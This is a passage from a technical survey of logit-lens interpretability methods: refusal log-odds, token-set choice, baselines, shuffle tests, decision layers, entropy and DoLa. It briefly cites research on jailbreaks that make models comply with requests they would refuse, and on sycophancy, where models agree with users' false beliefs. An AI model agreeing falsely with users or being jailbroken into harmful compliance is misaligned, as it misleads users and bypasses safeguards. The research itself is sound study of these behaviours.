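Published probability curves often have this shape. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studies what happens when a prompt tells Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word. Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27), and Rana describes the model as not yet having decided on any token. A curve so close to zero cannot show whether the word's score was already rising relative to those of other tokens. But Rana also calculated, in logits, how much each part of each layer adds to the word's final score, and the contributions of the feed-forward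 networks grow sharply towards the last layer, which supports a late change.

### Refusal against everything else

One can also compare a set with the whole remaining vocabulary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this to estimate whether a chat model would refuse a prompt without generating its reply. They chose a small set $R$ of tokens that typically open the model's refusals, added up their probabilities and took the log-odds:

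$$\text{refusal score} = \ln P(R) - \ln\big(1 - P(R)\big)$$

For the Gemma models, $R$ contained one token. The cut-off score is 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Arditi and colleagues applied the score to the model's output, but the formula also works with a lens's probabilities at any layer.

In the invented example, this score for $A$ would be −8.0 at layer 8, −4.0 at layer 16 and 2.7 at layer 24. It crosses zero between layers 16 and 24, but $A$ leads from layer 8 when compared with $B$ alone. A researcher could therefore give two different layers for the start of the same preference, depending on the comparison used.

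This score doesn't need a list of compliant openings, which is an advantage because an answer can begin with almost anything. But it counts any refusal opening missing from $R$ as compliance. If $R$ contained only "Sorry" and the model shifted its probability to "Unfortunately", the score would fall even though the model was just as likely to decline.

### Choosing the tokens

Most tokenizers have separate entries for "Sorry", "sorry" and "SORRY", and for each of these with a space in front. The forms with a space are common in the middle of a sentence, but a chat reply commonly starts with a form without one. A set that contains only the wrong form can miss nearly all of an option's probability.

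To calculate how likely the model was to answer with a word $X$, Rana lists the word as given, in lower case, capitalised and in upper case, each with and without a leading space. The total is

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot P(\text{end} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

The second factor is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Paris" counts but "Parisian" doesn't. This makes the variants mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The first version of the paper summed the probabilities of overlapping variants and capped the total at 1 when it went higher. Rana corrected this and several other errors and reran every experiment.

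Words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens cause another problem, because a lens reads one position at a time. If "Unfortunately" begins with the token "Un", the lens shows only the probability of "Un", which could also begin "Under" or "Unlock". Rana uses the first token of split words in the logit-lens readings and repeats the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose target is normally a single token. The main results also held on this subset.

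A phrase can be more specific than its first word. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's tendency to refuse by the probability of "I can't", which takes three tokens. The calculation appends the phrase to the prompt, multiplies the probabilities of the three tokens, and adds the results for the two kinds of apostrophe. The phrase accounts for about 88% of the model's refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts. But on a balanced sample, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one only 76% of the time, so the probability is a fairly rough guide to which prompts the model will refuse. The method also measures the third token's probability after "I can" has been added to the input, where the lens no longer shows the model's state before it has written anything.

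Single words such as "I" and "As" are convenient but ambiguous. "As an AI" often introduces a refusal, while "As of 2024" can introduce an ordinary fact. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the most common openings of non-refusing replies to questions about hazardous knowledge were "The" (31.2%) and "To" (28.2%), so "I" and "As" are not the usual way to start an answer to such questions. If the user asks for a diary entry, however, "I" is an obvious first word, and its probability has little to do with refusing.

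The choice of words to measure also depends on the kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies cases where Qwen3-1.7B declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer, not because the request is harmful. It finds a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes these cases and projects it through the unembedding to score tokens. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and the eleventh was "there", the second most common opening of such refusals. A word list built around "Sorry" would have missed this signal.

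Some tokens score highly in almost any context because they are frequent in the training text. This is called common-token bias, a name that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trace to a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues on using language models as classifiers. Researchers can add frequent tokens to a set without noticing when they split phrases into tokens. For example, Park and colleagues start with 21 compliance entries and 26 refusal entries, some of them phrases, and splitting those phrases brings in common words. If one set has more common tokens than the other, it may score higher at every layer and on every prompt.

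Set size has a similar effect on the log-odds. If every token has the same logit $z$, the log-sum-exp of a set of $n$ tokens is $z + \ln n$. With 20 refusal tokens in $A$ and 5 compliance tokens in $B$, the log-odds are therefore $\ln 20 - \ln 5 = \ln 4$, or about 1.39, even though all the tokens are equally likely. This value is correct if the model really spreads its refusals over 20 openings, since it would then open with a refusal token four times as often as with a compliance token, but it is misleading if the researcher simply thought of more ways to refuse than to comply.

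Subtracting $\ln n$ from the score of a set of $n$ tokens can overcorrect for its size. If one token in $A$ has a logit of 10 and the other 19 have logits of 0, those 19 add less than 0.001 to the log-sum-exp, but the correction subtracts $\ln 20$, about 3.0. Using the mean logit also removes the advantage of larger sets, but it gives the 19 irrelevant tokens most of the weight. It is usually more informative to drop tokens that never receive noticeable probability and to report how the result changes with smaller sets.

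No list of openings will be complete, but researchers can sometimes show that the omissions don't matter. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition for multiple-choice answers that also applies to token sets. If the probability outside both sets is smaller than the gap between them, assigning all of it to the less probable set would not reverse the order. In the invented example, the condition holds at layer 24, where the gap is 0.89 and the rest of the vocabulary has 0.017. At layer 16 the gap is 0.016 and the rest has 0.98, so the lead there depends on which tokens the researcher listed. This is a good reason to plot the two sets' combined probability next to the log-odds.

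### Removing the baseline

Many of these biases are present whatever the prompt asks, so a comparison between prompts can remove them. The basic quantity is the difference between the average separation in two groups of prompts:

$$D_\ell = \overline{S}_\ell(\text{group 1}) - \overline{S}_\ell(\text{group 2})$$

Suppose the log-odds of declining at layer 12 are 1.5 for the filing-cabinet request and average 1.4 for questions about stuck jars and jammed drawers, which the model answers. Subtracting this 1.4 baseline leaves only 0.1 that is specific to the request, and the rest comes from the token sets or the lens. The baseline has to come from the same layer because a lens can favour different tokens at different layers.

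Weng and colleagues subtract in this way, with harmful prompts in one group and harmless ones in the other. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the bias by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", and adjust the label scores to correct for it. Holtzman and colleagues reweight each answer by its probability given only the type of task, without the particular question, which is also a subtraction when written in logarithms.

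The baseline removes only what the two groups share. If the model refused all questions about containers, including jars and drawers, both groups would have high log-odds and $D_\ell$ would be near zero. In that case, the raw separation would better indicate what the model was about to do.

The prompts should also differ as little as possible apart from the property under study. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies sycophancy, here meaning a model's agreement with a user's false belief. Every prompt uses the same sentence frame, in which the user states an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Differences in length, politeness or question type therefore can't explain a difference in the readings.

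Sometimes the groups must be matched on how likely the model was to use the word in the first place. In Rana's data, $P_0$, the probability of the forbidden word without the instruction, averaged 0.80 for prompts where the model broke the instruction and 0.39 for those where it obeyed. Comparing the two groups without matching would show a large separation simply because the word was a more natural answer in one of them. Rana therefore sorts the prompts into five bands of $P_0$ and compares the groups within each band. The paper acknowledges that some circularity remains, because the groups are defined by whether the word appeared in the answer, which already requires the word to have a high probability at the final layer.

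Comparisons between models need a common scale as well as a baseline. Park and colleagues point out that a positive margin does not mean the same thing for Qwen as for Llama. In their study of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, they convert each average margin $M$ to a relative position:

$$RP = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

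The three averages cover successful jailbreaks, all harmful prompts, and harmless requests in the same jailbreak format. A relative position of 0 means successful jailbreaks look like harmful prompts in general, and 1 means they look like harmless ones. Values can lie far outside this range. One attack on Llama reached 3.80, although it succeeded on only 5 of 60 prompts. Because the harmful average includes the successful attacks, the relative position shrinks towards 0 as the success rate rises, even if the model's internal processing stays the same.

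### Testing for chance and for chosen tokens

A large vocabulary makes it easy to find tokens that separate two groups of prompts by chance. Suppose a model refused five prompts and answered five others, and the lens's scores are unrelated to which ones it refused. A given token has a 1 in 252 chance of scoring higher on all five refused prompts than on any of the answered ones, so on average about 200 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would do so. A researcher who built the refusal set from these tokens would see perfect separation on the same ten prompts, but probably none on new ones.

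The remedy is to choose the tokens using one group of prompts and measure the separation on another. For example, one can collect the openings of actual refusals from half the prompts, fix the token sets, and then measure the separation at each layer on the other half. A second pair of sets that shares no words with the first provides a further check. If "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" become more probable than the opposing tokens at the same layer as "I can't" does, the result is less likely to depend on one unusual token.

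Weng and colleagues compare their refusal set with 16 matched control vocabularies. They measure how much each type of layer component raises the refusal set's score on harmful prompts, then divide this by the median for the controls. A ratio near 1 would mean that the component raises the control sets' scores about as much. For feed-forward networks, the ratio was 1.10 before the training that turns a base model into an assistant and 4.20 afterwards. The comparison guards against the sharpening problem because a general increase in logit size would also affect the control sets.

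Label shuffling tests whether a difference between two groups of prompts could be due to chance. The test keeps each prompt's whole trajectory of log-odds, reassigns the labels, such as "refused" or "answered", at random, and recalculates $D_\ell$. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference arises when the labels carry no information. Pandey makes 1,000 shuffles and compares the real difference at each layer with the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. In all three models tested, the real difference exceeded that percentile at several layers.

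Testing every layer separately also risks false positives. An 80-layer model gives 81 readings, counting the embedding, and on average about four of them would pass a 5% threshold by chance. A stricter version of the shuffling test records the largest difference at any layer in each shuffle, and requires the largest difference in the unshuffled data to exceed 95% of those maxima. Park and colleagues use shuffling to compare 12 combinations of model and attack. After they adjust their threshold for the number of tests, 7 of the 12 remain significant.

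Replies to the same prompt are not independent, so if a researcher draws 16 replies to each prompt, all 16 should get the same label in each shuffle. Otherwise the test overstates the number of independent samples. Shuffling also cannot replace matched prompts, because if only the refused prompts mention locks, a separation that passes the test may still reflect the topic rather than the refusal.

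### A hallucination detector built from token groups

A classifier can also take whole trajectories as input. Lee and Yoshinaga tried this in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, a paper for the March 2026 annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, which does not peer-review its proceedings. The task is narrower than the title suggests, because the model reads a statement and must answer with exactly one word, "True" or "False", and a hallucination is a wrong answer.

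The paper uses the logit lens to track six groups of tokens, with "True", "Yes" and "Correct" on one side and "False", "No" and "Incorrect" on the other. Each group contains its word in three letter cases, with and without a leading space. The paper describes the trajectories as probability masses, but its formula takes the mean logit of each group, so rare forms such as "TRUE" count as much as "True". A small neural network receives the six groups' values separately for each layer, from the first up to a chosen one, and estimates whether the statement is true. For all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the network receives 192 numbers, compared with 4,096 in a single residual-stream vector.

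The dataset contains 6,084 true and false statements from six domains, such as cities and scientific facts. The classifier is trained on five domains and tested on the sixth. Lee and Yoshinaga compare it with SAPLMA, an earlier method that applies the same kind of network to the full vector at its best-performing layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Model's own answer | Full vector (SAPLMA) | Token-group trajectories |
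|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 90.8 | 89.9 |

Accuracy with the trajectories is within about two percentage points of accuracy with the full vectors, so six groups of tokens preserve most of the information SAPLMA can use. The gain over accepting the model's answer is 23 points for the smallest model but less than one point for the two largest. Lee and Yoshinaga do not test a classifier that uses the six groups at only one layer, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the path through the layers and how much from the scores near the last layer.

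Lee and Yoshinaga also plot how the rank of each group's highest-ranked token changes across the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. When the model answers correctly, the chosen group's token rises quickly to first place and the other group's falls well behind. When it answers wrongly, the gap is narrower and the rank of the losing group's token varies more from statement to statement. They interpret this as hesitation, but the average gap could also be narrow because each group clearly leads on some of the statements.

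Across the models, the affirmative words tend to rise earlier than the negative ones, whether the statement is true or false. Lee and Yoshinaga suggest that the models affirm by default and need further layers to suppress that tendency. The lens or the frequency of the words "True" and "Yes" could also produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, an early lead for "True" is weak evidence of how the model will judge a particular statement until one subtracts the average trajectory at each layer.

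## Finding the layer at which an answer settles

A trajectory gives the separation between two options at every layer. To compare prompts or models, researchers often reduce it to a single number, the layer at which the answer settled. They mainly use three rules to find that layer:

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : S_\ell > \tau\}$$

$$\ell_{\text{settle}} = \min\{\ell : \text{top}_{\ell'} = \text{top}_L \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

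$$\ell_{\text{steep}} = \arg\max_\ell\,(S_\ell - S_{\ell-1})$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the separation in favour of the eventual winner at layer $\ell$, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\text{top}_\ell$ is the top-ranked token at that layer, and $L$ is the last layer. The first crossing is the earliest layer where the separation exceeds the threshold. The settling layer is the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same. The steepest-change layer is where the separation increases most.

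The three rules can give three different layers. The table shows invented log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" in an eight-layer model that declines the filing-cabinet request.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

With a threshold of 0, the first crossing is at layer 3. "Sorry" loses its lead at layer 4, regains it at layer 5 and keeps it from then on, so layer 5 is the settling layer if one compares only these two tokens. The largest gain, 2.1, comes at layer 7. Depending on the criterion, one could therefore use the same readings to place the decision before the middle of the model or almost at the end.

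The result also depends on the threshold and the scale. With a threshold of 1, the first crossing moves to layer 7. With ranks instead, "Sorry" rises from second to first place at layers 3 and 5 and doesn't move at layer 7, so layers 3 and 5 tie for the steepest change.

Noise affects the first crossing most. If a lens ranked four answer letters at random at each layer, the eventual answer would first reach the top at layer 4 on average. The settling layer is more robust because a chance lead doesn't count unless it lasts. Random rankings in the layers just before the true settling point would lower the measured settling layer by only a third of a layer on average. The steepest-change rule always gives a layer, even for a curve that rises almost evenly, so it is important to report the size of the change too.

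One can apply a rule for finding the settling layer to each prompt separately or to an average over many prompts. If each of 100 answers jumps to first place at a single layer, but those layers are spread evenly across 20 layers, the average rank improves gradually. A sharp step in the average means that many answers moved at the same layer, though not necessarily all of them.

In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) counted the layers between the one where the correct token first ranked top and the one from which it stayed top. When the model had to find one relevant document among several, this gap was larger on average if the document was in the middle of a long prompt. The study is small and its results are preliminary, but they show how recording only the first of these layers could miss many later layers in which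 the answer was still changing.

### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal apply the steepest-change rule to multiple-choice questions. They list four options in the prompt, instruct the model to output only the letter of the correct one, and end with an opening bracket so that the next token should be a letter. At each layer, they use the logit lens to rank the four letters, with 1 as the top rank. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer at which the average rank of the model's eventual answer falls most.

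The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign. It selects the layer that maximises $\overline{\text{rank}}_\ell - \overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1}$, which is where the eventual answer loses the most ground. The formula that matches the definition in words is

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\left(\overline{\text{rank}}_{\ell-1} - \overline{\text{rank}}_\ell\right)$$

The published ranks all improve at the reported layers, so the mistake appears to be only in the printed formula.

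Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 random questions from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, QASC requires the model to combine several facts, MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of academic subjects, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. If a question had more than four options, they kept the correct one and three others chosen at random. The table shows the results for CommonsenseQA. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the correct letter ranked first among the four.

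| Model | Parameters | Decision layer | Accuracy one layer before | Accuracy at that layer | Accuracy at the last layer | Average rank of the eventual answer at the decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| Mistral | 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Granite 3.3 | 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.73 |

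In Qwen, the logit-lens ranking of the letters is practically settled at layer 25. The logit lens shows almost no sign of the correct answer at layer 24, where random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, but nearly all of the model's final accuracy at layer 25. The eventual answer's average rank is 1.01 over 100 questions, so it already ranks first on 99 of them and second on the other. Accuracy then falls by one question, presumably the same one.

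In each model, the decision layer was the same for CommonsenseQA, QASC and MMLU-Pro. On SuperGPQA, it stayed the same in Qwen and Mistral but moved from layer 32 to 33 in Granite and from 18 to 23 in Llama. Llama's accuracy on SuperGPQA rose from 0.29 to 0.41 at layer 23, then fell to 0.32 at the last layer. With 100 questions, 0.32 is not clearly better than chance.

Fine-tuning changed the layer at which the answer settled in only one of eight comparisons, moving it from 23 to 18 for Llama on SuperGPQA. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions for each dataset, using low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the model's weights. Giving QASC questions three or five options instead of four didn't change the layer in either model.

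### Later layers still change answers

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe the decision layer as where the model commits to its final answer. This description fits Qwen much better than the other three models. In Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises by 17 percentage points after layer 18, so later layers must change at least 17 of the 100 answers.

The real number is higher, because changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right in the accuracy figure. At layer 18, the eventual answer's rank has a published mean of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.81, which is only possible if that answer was not yet ranked first on about a third of the questions. For Granite on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rises only from 0.45 to 0.47 after the decision layer, but the eventual answer's rank at that layer has a mean of 1.90 and a standard deviation of 1.01. By the same calculation,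 later layers changed the leading letter on more than four questions in ten.

The paper suggests removing the layers above the decision layer to save computation. In Llama, this would remove 14 of 32 layers on the three datasets where the decision layer is 18. But according to the paper's own readings, it would lower accuracy on those datasets by 14 to 17 percentage points. In Qwen, accuracy at the decision layer is within 3 points of accuracy at the last layer on all four datasets.

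The jump is also less distinct when the prompt labels the options with roman numerals. With letters, Qwen's accuracy on QASC is 0.70 at layer 25 and 0.72 at the final layer, and ordinary numerals give almost the same results. With roman numerals, accuracy rises from 0.57 to 0.77 between those layers. The steepest-change rule gives the same layer in all three cases, even though accuracy improves much more over the last eleven layers with roman numerals.

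### Choosing an answer or choosing a letter

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal think the decision layer has a role specific to multiple-choice questions. They argue that it isn't where the model stores the relevant facts, since it hardly varies between datasets. The layer could be where the model works out which option is correct, or where it converts an option it has already chosen into a letter. Their measurements track only the letters, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

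Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, provide evidence that late layers convert the answer to a letter. They built an easy task in which the prompt states a fact, such as that corn is yellow, then asks for the colour of corn and offers four colours labelled A to D. The model only has to find the letter next to "yellow". They compared this task with MMLU and with HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the predicted letter gained most at layers 26 and 29, and the important layers were largely the same for all three tasks. This suggests that these layers do not work out the answers to hard questions, since they also matter when the prompt states the answer.

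The lens may also show the choice at a later layer than the one where it forms. In the same model, copying the vector from layer 24 into another run was enough to change the answer, although the letter's score rose most at later layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a few more layers to turn the information in that vector into a high score for the letter.

They also replaced A, B, C and D with unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the new labels only in later layers. Tracking only Q, Z, R and X would miss this step. The late rise in accuracy with roman numerals could have a similar cause, but the Hard Decision Layer study did not test this.

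### Settling in ordinary text

Multiple-choice prompts restrict the next token to a few labels. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ran a preliminary test without this restriction, using Qwen on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They tracked the ten most likely tokens at the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th steps of the solution. As in the multiple-choice tests, the most likely token tended to stabilise around layer 25, but the overall change was less pronounced. The other nine tokens showed no clear pattern.

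*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) also used the logit lens, measuring the layer at which each generated token settled in six open models. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The share was above half in every model except Llama.

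These figures suggest later decisions than the multiple-choice study does, but the two measurements differ. Hu's rule requires the eventual token to stay ahead of every other token in the vocabulary, while the Hard Decision Layer is based on only the four answer letters. "B" can overtake "A", "C" and "D" at layer 18 while thousands of other tokens still rank higher. Hu also found a settling layer for each token, whereas the multiple-choice study took the layer where an average changed most steeply.

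The layer at which an answer settles also depends on the kind of token and its position in the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, recorded the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's eventual output token top. For determiners, such as "the", this was around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which each have 32 layers. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was closer to layer 20. In three-token answers to factual questions, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Results were qualitatively similar when they instead recorded the layer from which the token stayed at or above a given rank.

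Refusals and answers are hard to compare because their opening words can differ in how easy they are to predict. If a model starts an answer with "The" and a refusal with "Unfortunately", the answer might become readable at an earlier layer because "The" is easier to predict. The difference in settling layers would then reflect the opening words rather than the layer at which the decision to comply or decline formed.

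### Guessing, gathering options and choosing

The first crossing and the settling layer do not show which tokens ranked highest before the answer took the lead. Gupta and colleagues examined this earlier stage by tracking the top-ranked token across the whole vocabulary in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used short extracts from Wikipedia and sorted tokens by how often they occur there.

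The ten most common tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions at the first layer of Pythia and about a third at the last. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer, and early predictions outside the 1,000 most common tokens almost always changed. Gupta and colleagues call this process "Guess-then-Refine". In their account, the early layers predict common tokens because they have little information about the context, and later layers replace them with more suitable ones.

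The readings clearly show that early predictions are replaced, but it is less certain whether the model itself makes those predictions. When a vector contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens usually shows a common token. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in early layers are rare, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in decoding those layers.

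They also retrained the tuned lens while reducing the influence of "the" on training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, which makes it less likely that the result comes from giving one frequent token too much weight in training. The result doesn't show that the model would output "the" if it had to stop at an early layer, or that later layers use the word as a candidate answer.

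For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Gupta and colleagues found two further stages. They gave each model four worked examples and a new question, then tracked the ranks of the possible answers. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top of the vocabulary ranking. In the second half, their order changed until one settled in first place. On MMLU, the top-ranked letter in Pythia kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. When the task was to classify text as positive or negative, "positive" ranked higher on average until the last layer.

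The second result shows why an early lead can be misleading. "Positive" may lead because the model favours that word whatever the text says, just as it favours "True" and "Yes" in Lee and Yoshinaga's trajectories. If the model eventually classifies a text as negative, the first crossing of "positive" would reflect this default rather than a judgement about the text.

Gupta and colleagues define the boundary between gathering options and choosing among them as the earliest layer at which the valid answers take all the top places. If the valid answers are four letters, for example, those letters must hold the first four ranks in any order. When they copied vectors from the sentiment task into runs on MMLU, the type of answer changed at about this boundary in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the lens placed the boundary too late because "Neutral", which was not an allowed answer, stayed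 near the top in the sentiment task, and lower-case letters sometimes took the place of capitals in MMLU. A rule that requires an exact list of tokens can therefore miss a stage that the model has already reached.

### Measuring how many candidates remain

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, avoid choosing a list of tokens. They calculate the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at each layer:

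$$H_\ell = -\sum_t p_\ell(t)\,\ln p_\ell(t)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. If "Sorry", "Sure" and "To" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 0.83. Since $e^{0.83}$ is about 2.3, the distribution is roughly as spread out as one with 2.3 equally likely tokens.

Ali and colleagues call an increase in entropy from one layer to the next "expansion", because more tokens become plausible, and a decrease "pruning". To test this interpretation, they counted how many of the most probable tokens were needed to reach a total probability of 60%. The rank correlation between changes in this number and changes in entropy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four models.

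A fall in entropy doesn't show which token ranks first. If "Sorry" and "Sure" exchanged probabilities between two layers, the model's preference would reverse but the entropy would stay the same. Entropy can also fall before the answer settles. Hu found that it typically fell in the middle layers, as the distribution narrowed to a few candidates, and that the lens consistently ranked the eventual token first only in later layers. This is compatible with the separate stages that Gupta and colleagues describe.

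Ali and colleagues tested how much expansion and pruning layers matter by skipping some of them. For each MMLU question, they skipped between 10% and 50% of the model's layers, starting with those where entropy rose most (expansion) or fell most (pruning). For comparison, they also skipped layers at random. Skipping expansion layers usually reduced accuracy more than skipping pruning layers. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-2B, pruning layers mattered more.

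These results show that the layers matter for answering, but they do not show that the layers matter because they add candidates. In the Llama models, entropy starts low and then rises to a long plateau, so the largest rise may occur at a fairly low layer. Removing such a layer would change the input to every layer above it, and accuracy could collapse for reasons unrelated to the number of candidates.

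### The order in which lower-ranked tokens settle

Once the top-ranked token has settled, the rest of the ranking can still change. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extcends the settling layer to lower ranks. The settling layer for rank $k$ is the earliest layer from which the token in that position stays the same. In the paper's example from GPT2-XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

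They tested this order on 60,000 tokens from news articles. On average, the first rank settled before the second, the second before the third, and so on up to the fifth, but the agreement was only moderate, and many individual cases did not follow the order exactly. They included only cases where the first rank settled in the first 85% of the model's layers, so that the other ranks had enough layers left to settle. This leaves out many answers that settle near the end, such as the paper's own "toy" example, which settles at layer 44 of 48.

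Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, finding the best token first, then the second best, and so on. In GPT2-XL, a simple classifier identified from a vector which task the model was supposedly working on with 91% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. But a version of GPT2-XL with random weights also tended to settle its top four tokens in order, and the same kind of classifier reached 86% on it, against 33% for guessing. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the transformer architecture.

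If so, the order is weak evidence of deliberate selection, since an untrained model has learned nothing about which tokens are suitable. The order may arise because the highest scores in a large vocabulary tend to be further apart than the scores below them. Small additions from later layers would then change the lower ranks more easily, and the top rank would usually settle first.

The order of the remaining tokens still matters for measuring separation. After a model has settled on "Sorry", the position of "Sure" can continue to change, and the log-odds between them will change with it. The separation can therefore rise in late layers because the losing option declines after the winner has settled. Plotting each option's score alongside the difference would show which of them moved.

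### Differences between models

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that the decision layer comes earlier, as a share of depth, in larger models. It is 80% of the way through Granite (2 billion parameters), 69% through Qwen (4 billion), 62.5% through Mistral (7 billion) and 56% through Llama (8 billion). They suggest that answers settle earlier in models with more capacity. But they tested only one model of each size, each from a different developer, so the trend could equally come from differences in architecture or training data.

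Ali and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt the effect of size. They compared the entropy profiles of 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 100 million to 9 billion parameters. The profiles grouped by family rather than size, and were similar within a family once layers were converted to percentages of depth. GPT models started with high entropy that gradually fell, unlike the Llama models. Entropy doesn't show which answer a model favors, so these results don't rule out an effect of size. A proper test would measure the decision layer in several sizes of one model family.

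The separation between correct and incorrect answers also develops differently from model to model. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, examined this in a study of DoLa, a method that tries to make models more factual by comparing two layers. DoLa takes an earlier layer $P$ whose logit-lens distribution differs strongly from the final one, and scores each plausible token by $\ln p_L(t) - \ln p_P(t)$. For a correct token $a$ and an incorrect token $b$, the difference between their scores is

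$$\left[\ln p_L(a) - \ln p_L(b)\right] - \left[\ln p_P(a) - \ln p_P(b)\right] = S_L - S_P$$

DoLa therefore ranks the two tokens by how much their separation changes between the layers. It can correct a mistake if the incorrect token had a larger lead at layer $P$ than at the final layer. If the two tokens were equally likely at layer $P$, $S_P$ is zero and their order stays the same.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers. Even with the best settings they found for each model, the share of questions on which the correct answer received the highest probability rose in only two models. It rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B, from the only model family tested in the study that introduced DoLa, and from 0.23 to 0.26 in Pythia. It did not change in five models and fell in three, including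 from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B.

The layer-by-layer probabilities may explain why DoLa gained little in most models. In several models, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both stayed near zero and then began to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer provided little useful contrast. Raw probability curves can hide small differences near zero, but DoLa uses logarithms, which magnify such differences, and its gains were still small. The shared rise also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that models gather the possible answers before choosing among them. A jump in the correct answer's probability may therefore mark the layer where all the candidates become more likely, rather than the layer where the model distinguishes the correct one.

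Gemma 2 9B differed most from the others. Its top-ranked token had a logit-lens probability of almost 1 in the early layers, so a rule that picks the first confident prediction would place the decision there. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, vocabulary sizes, attention types and other architectural features, but found none that explained the differences between models. They also examined OLMo, whose developers released versions from different stages of training. After 100 billion tokens of training, its probabilities already rose in the late layers, and the pattern at the end of the first main training stage did not differ significantly from the pattern at the end of the second.

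## Behaviour changes: refusal, agreement, forbidden words and language

A multiple-choice prompt lists the possible answers, so researchers know which tokens to compare. To study refusal or agreement with a mistaken user, they must first choose words that represent each behaviour and a position in the text at which to measure those words' probabilities. Several studies have done this with the logit lens for refusals, agreement with false beliefs, forbidden words and the language of an answer.

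### Refusing a request

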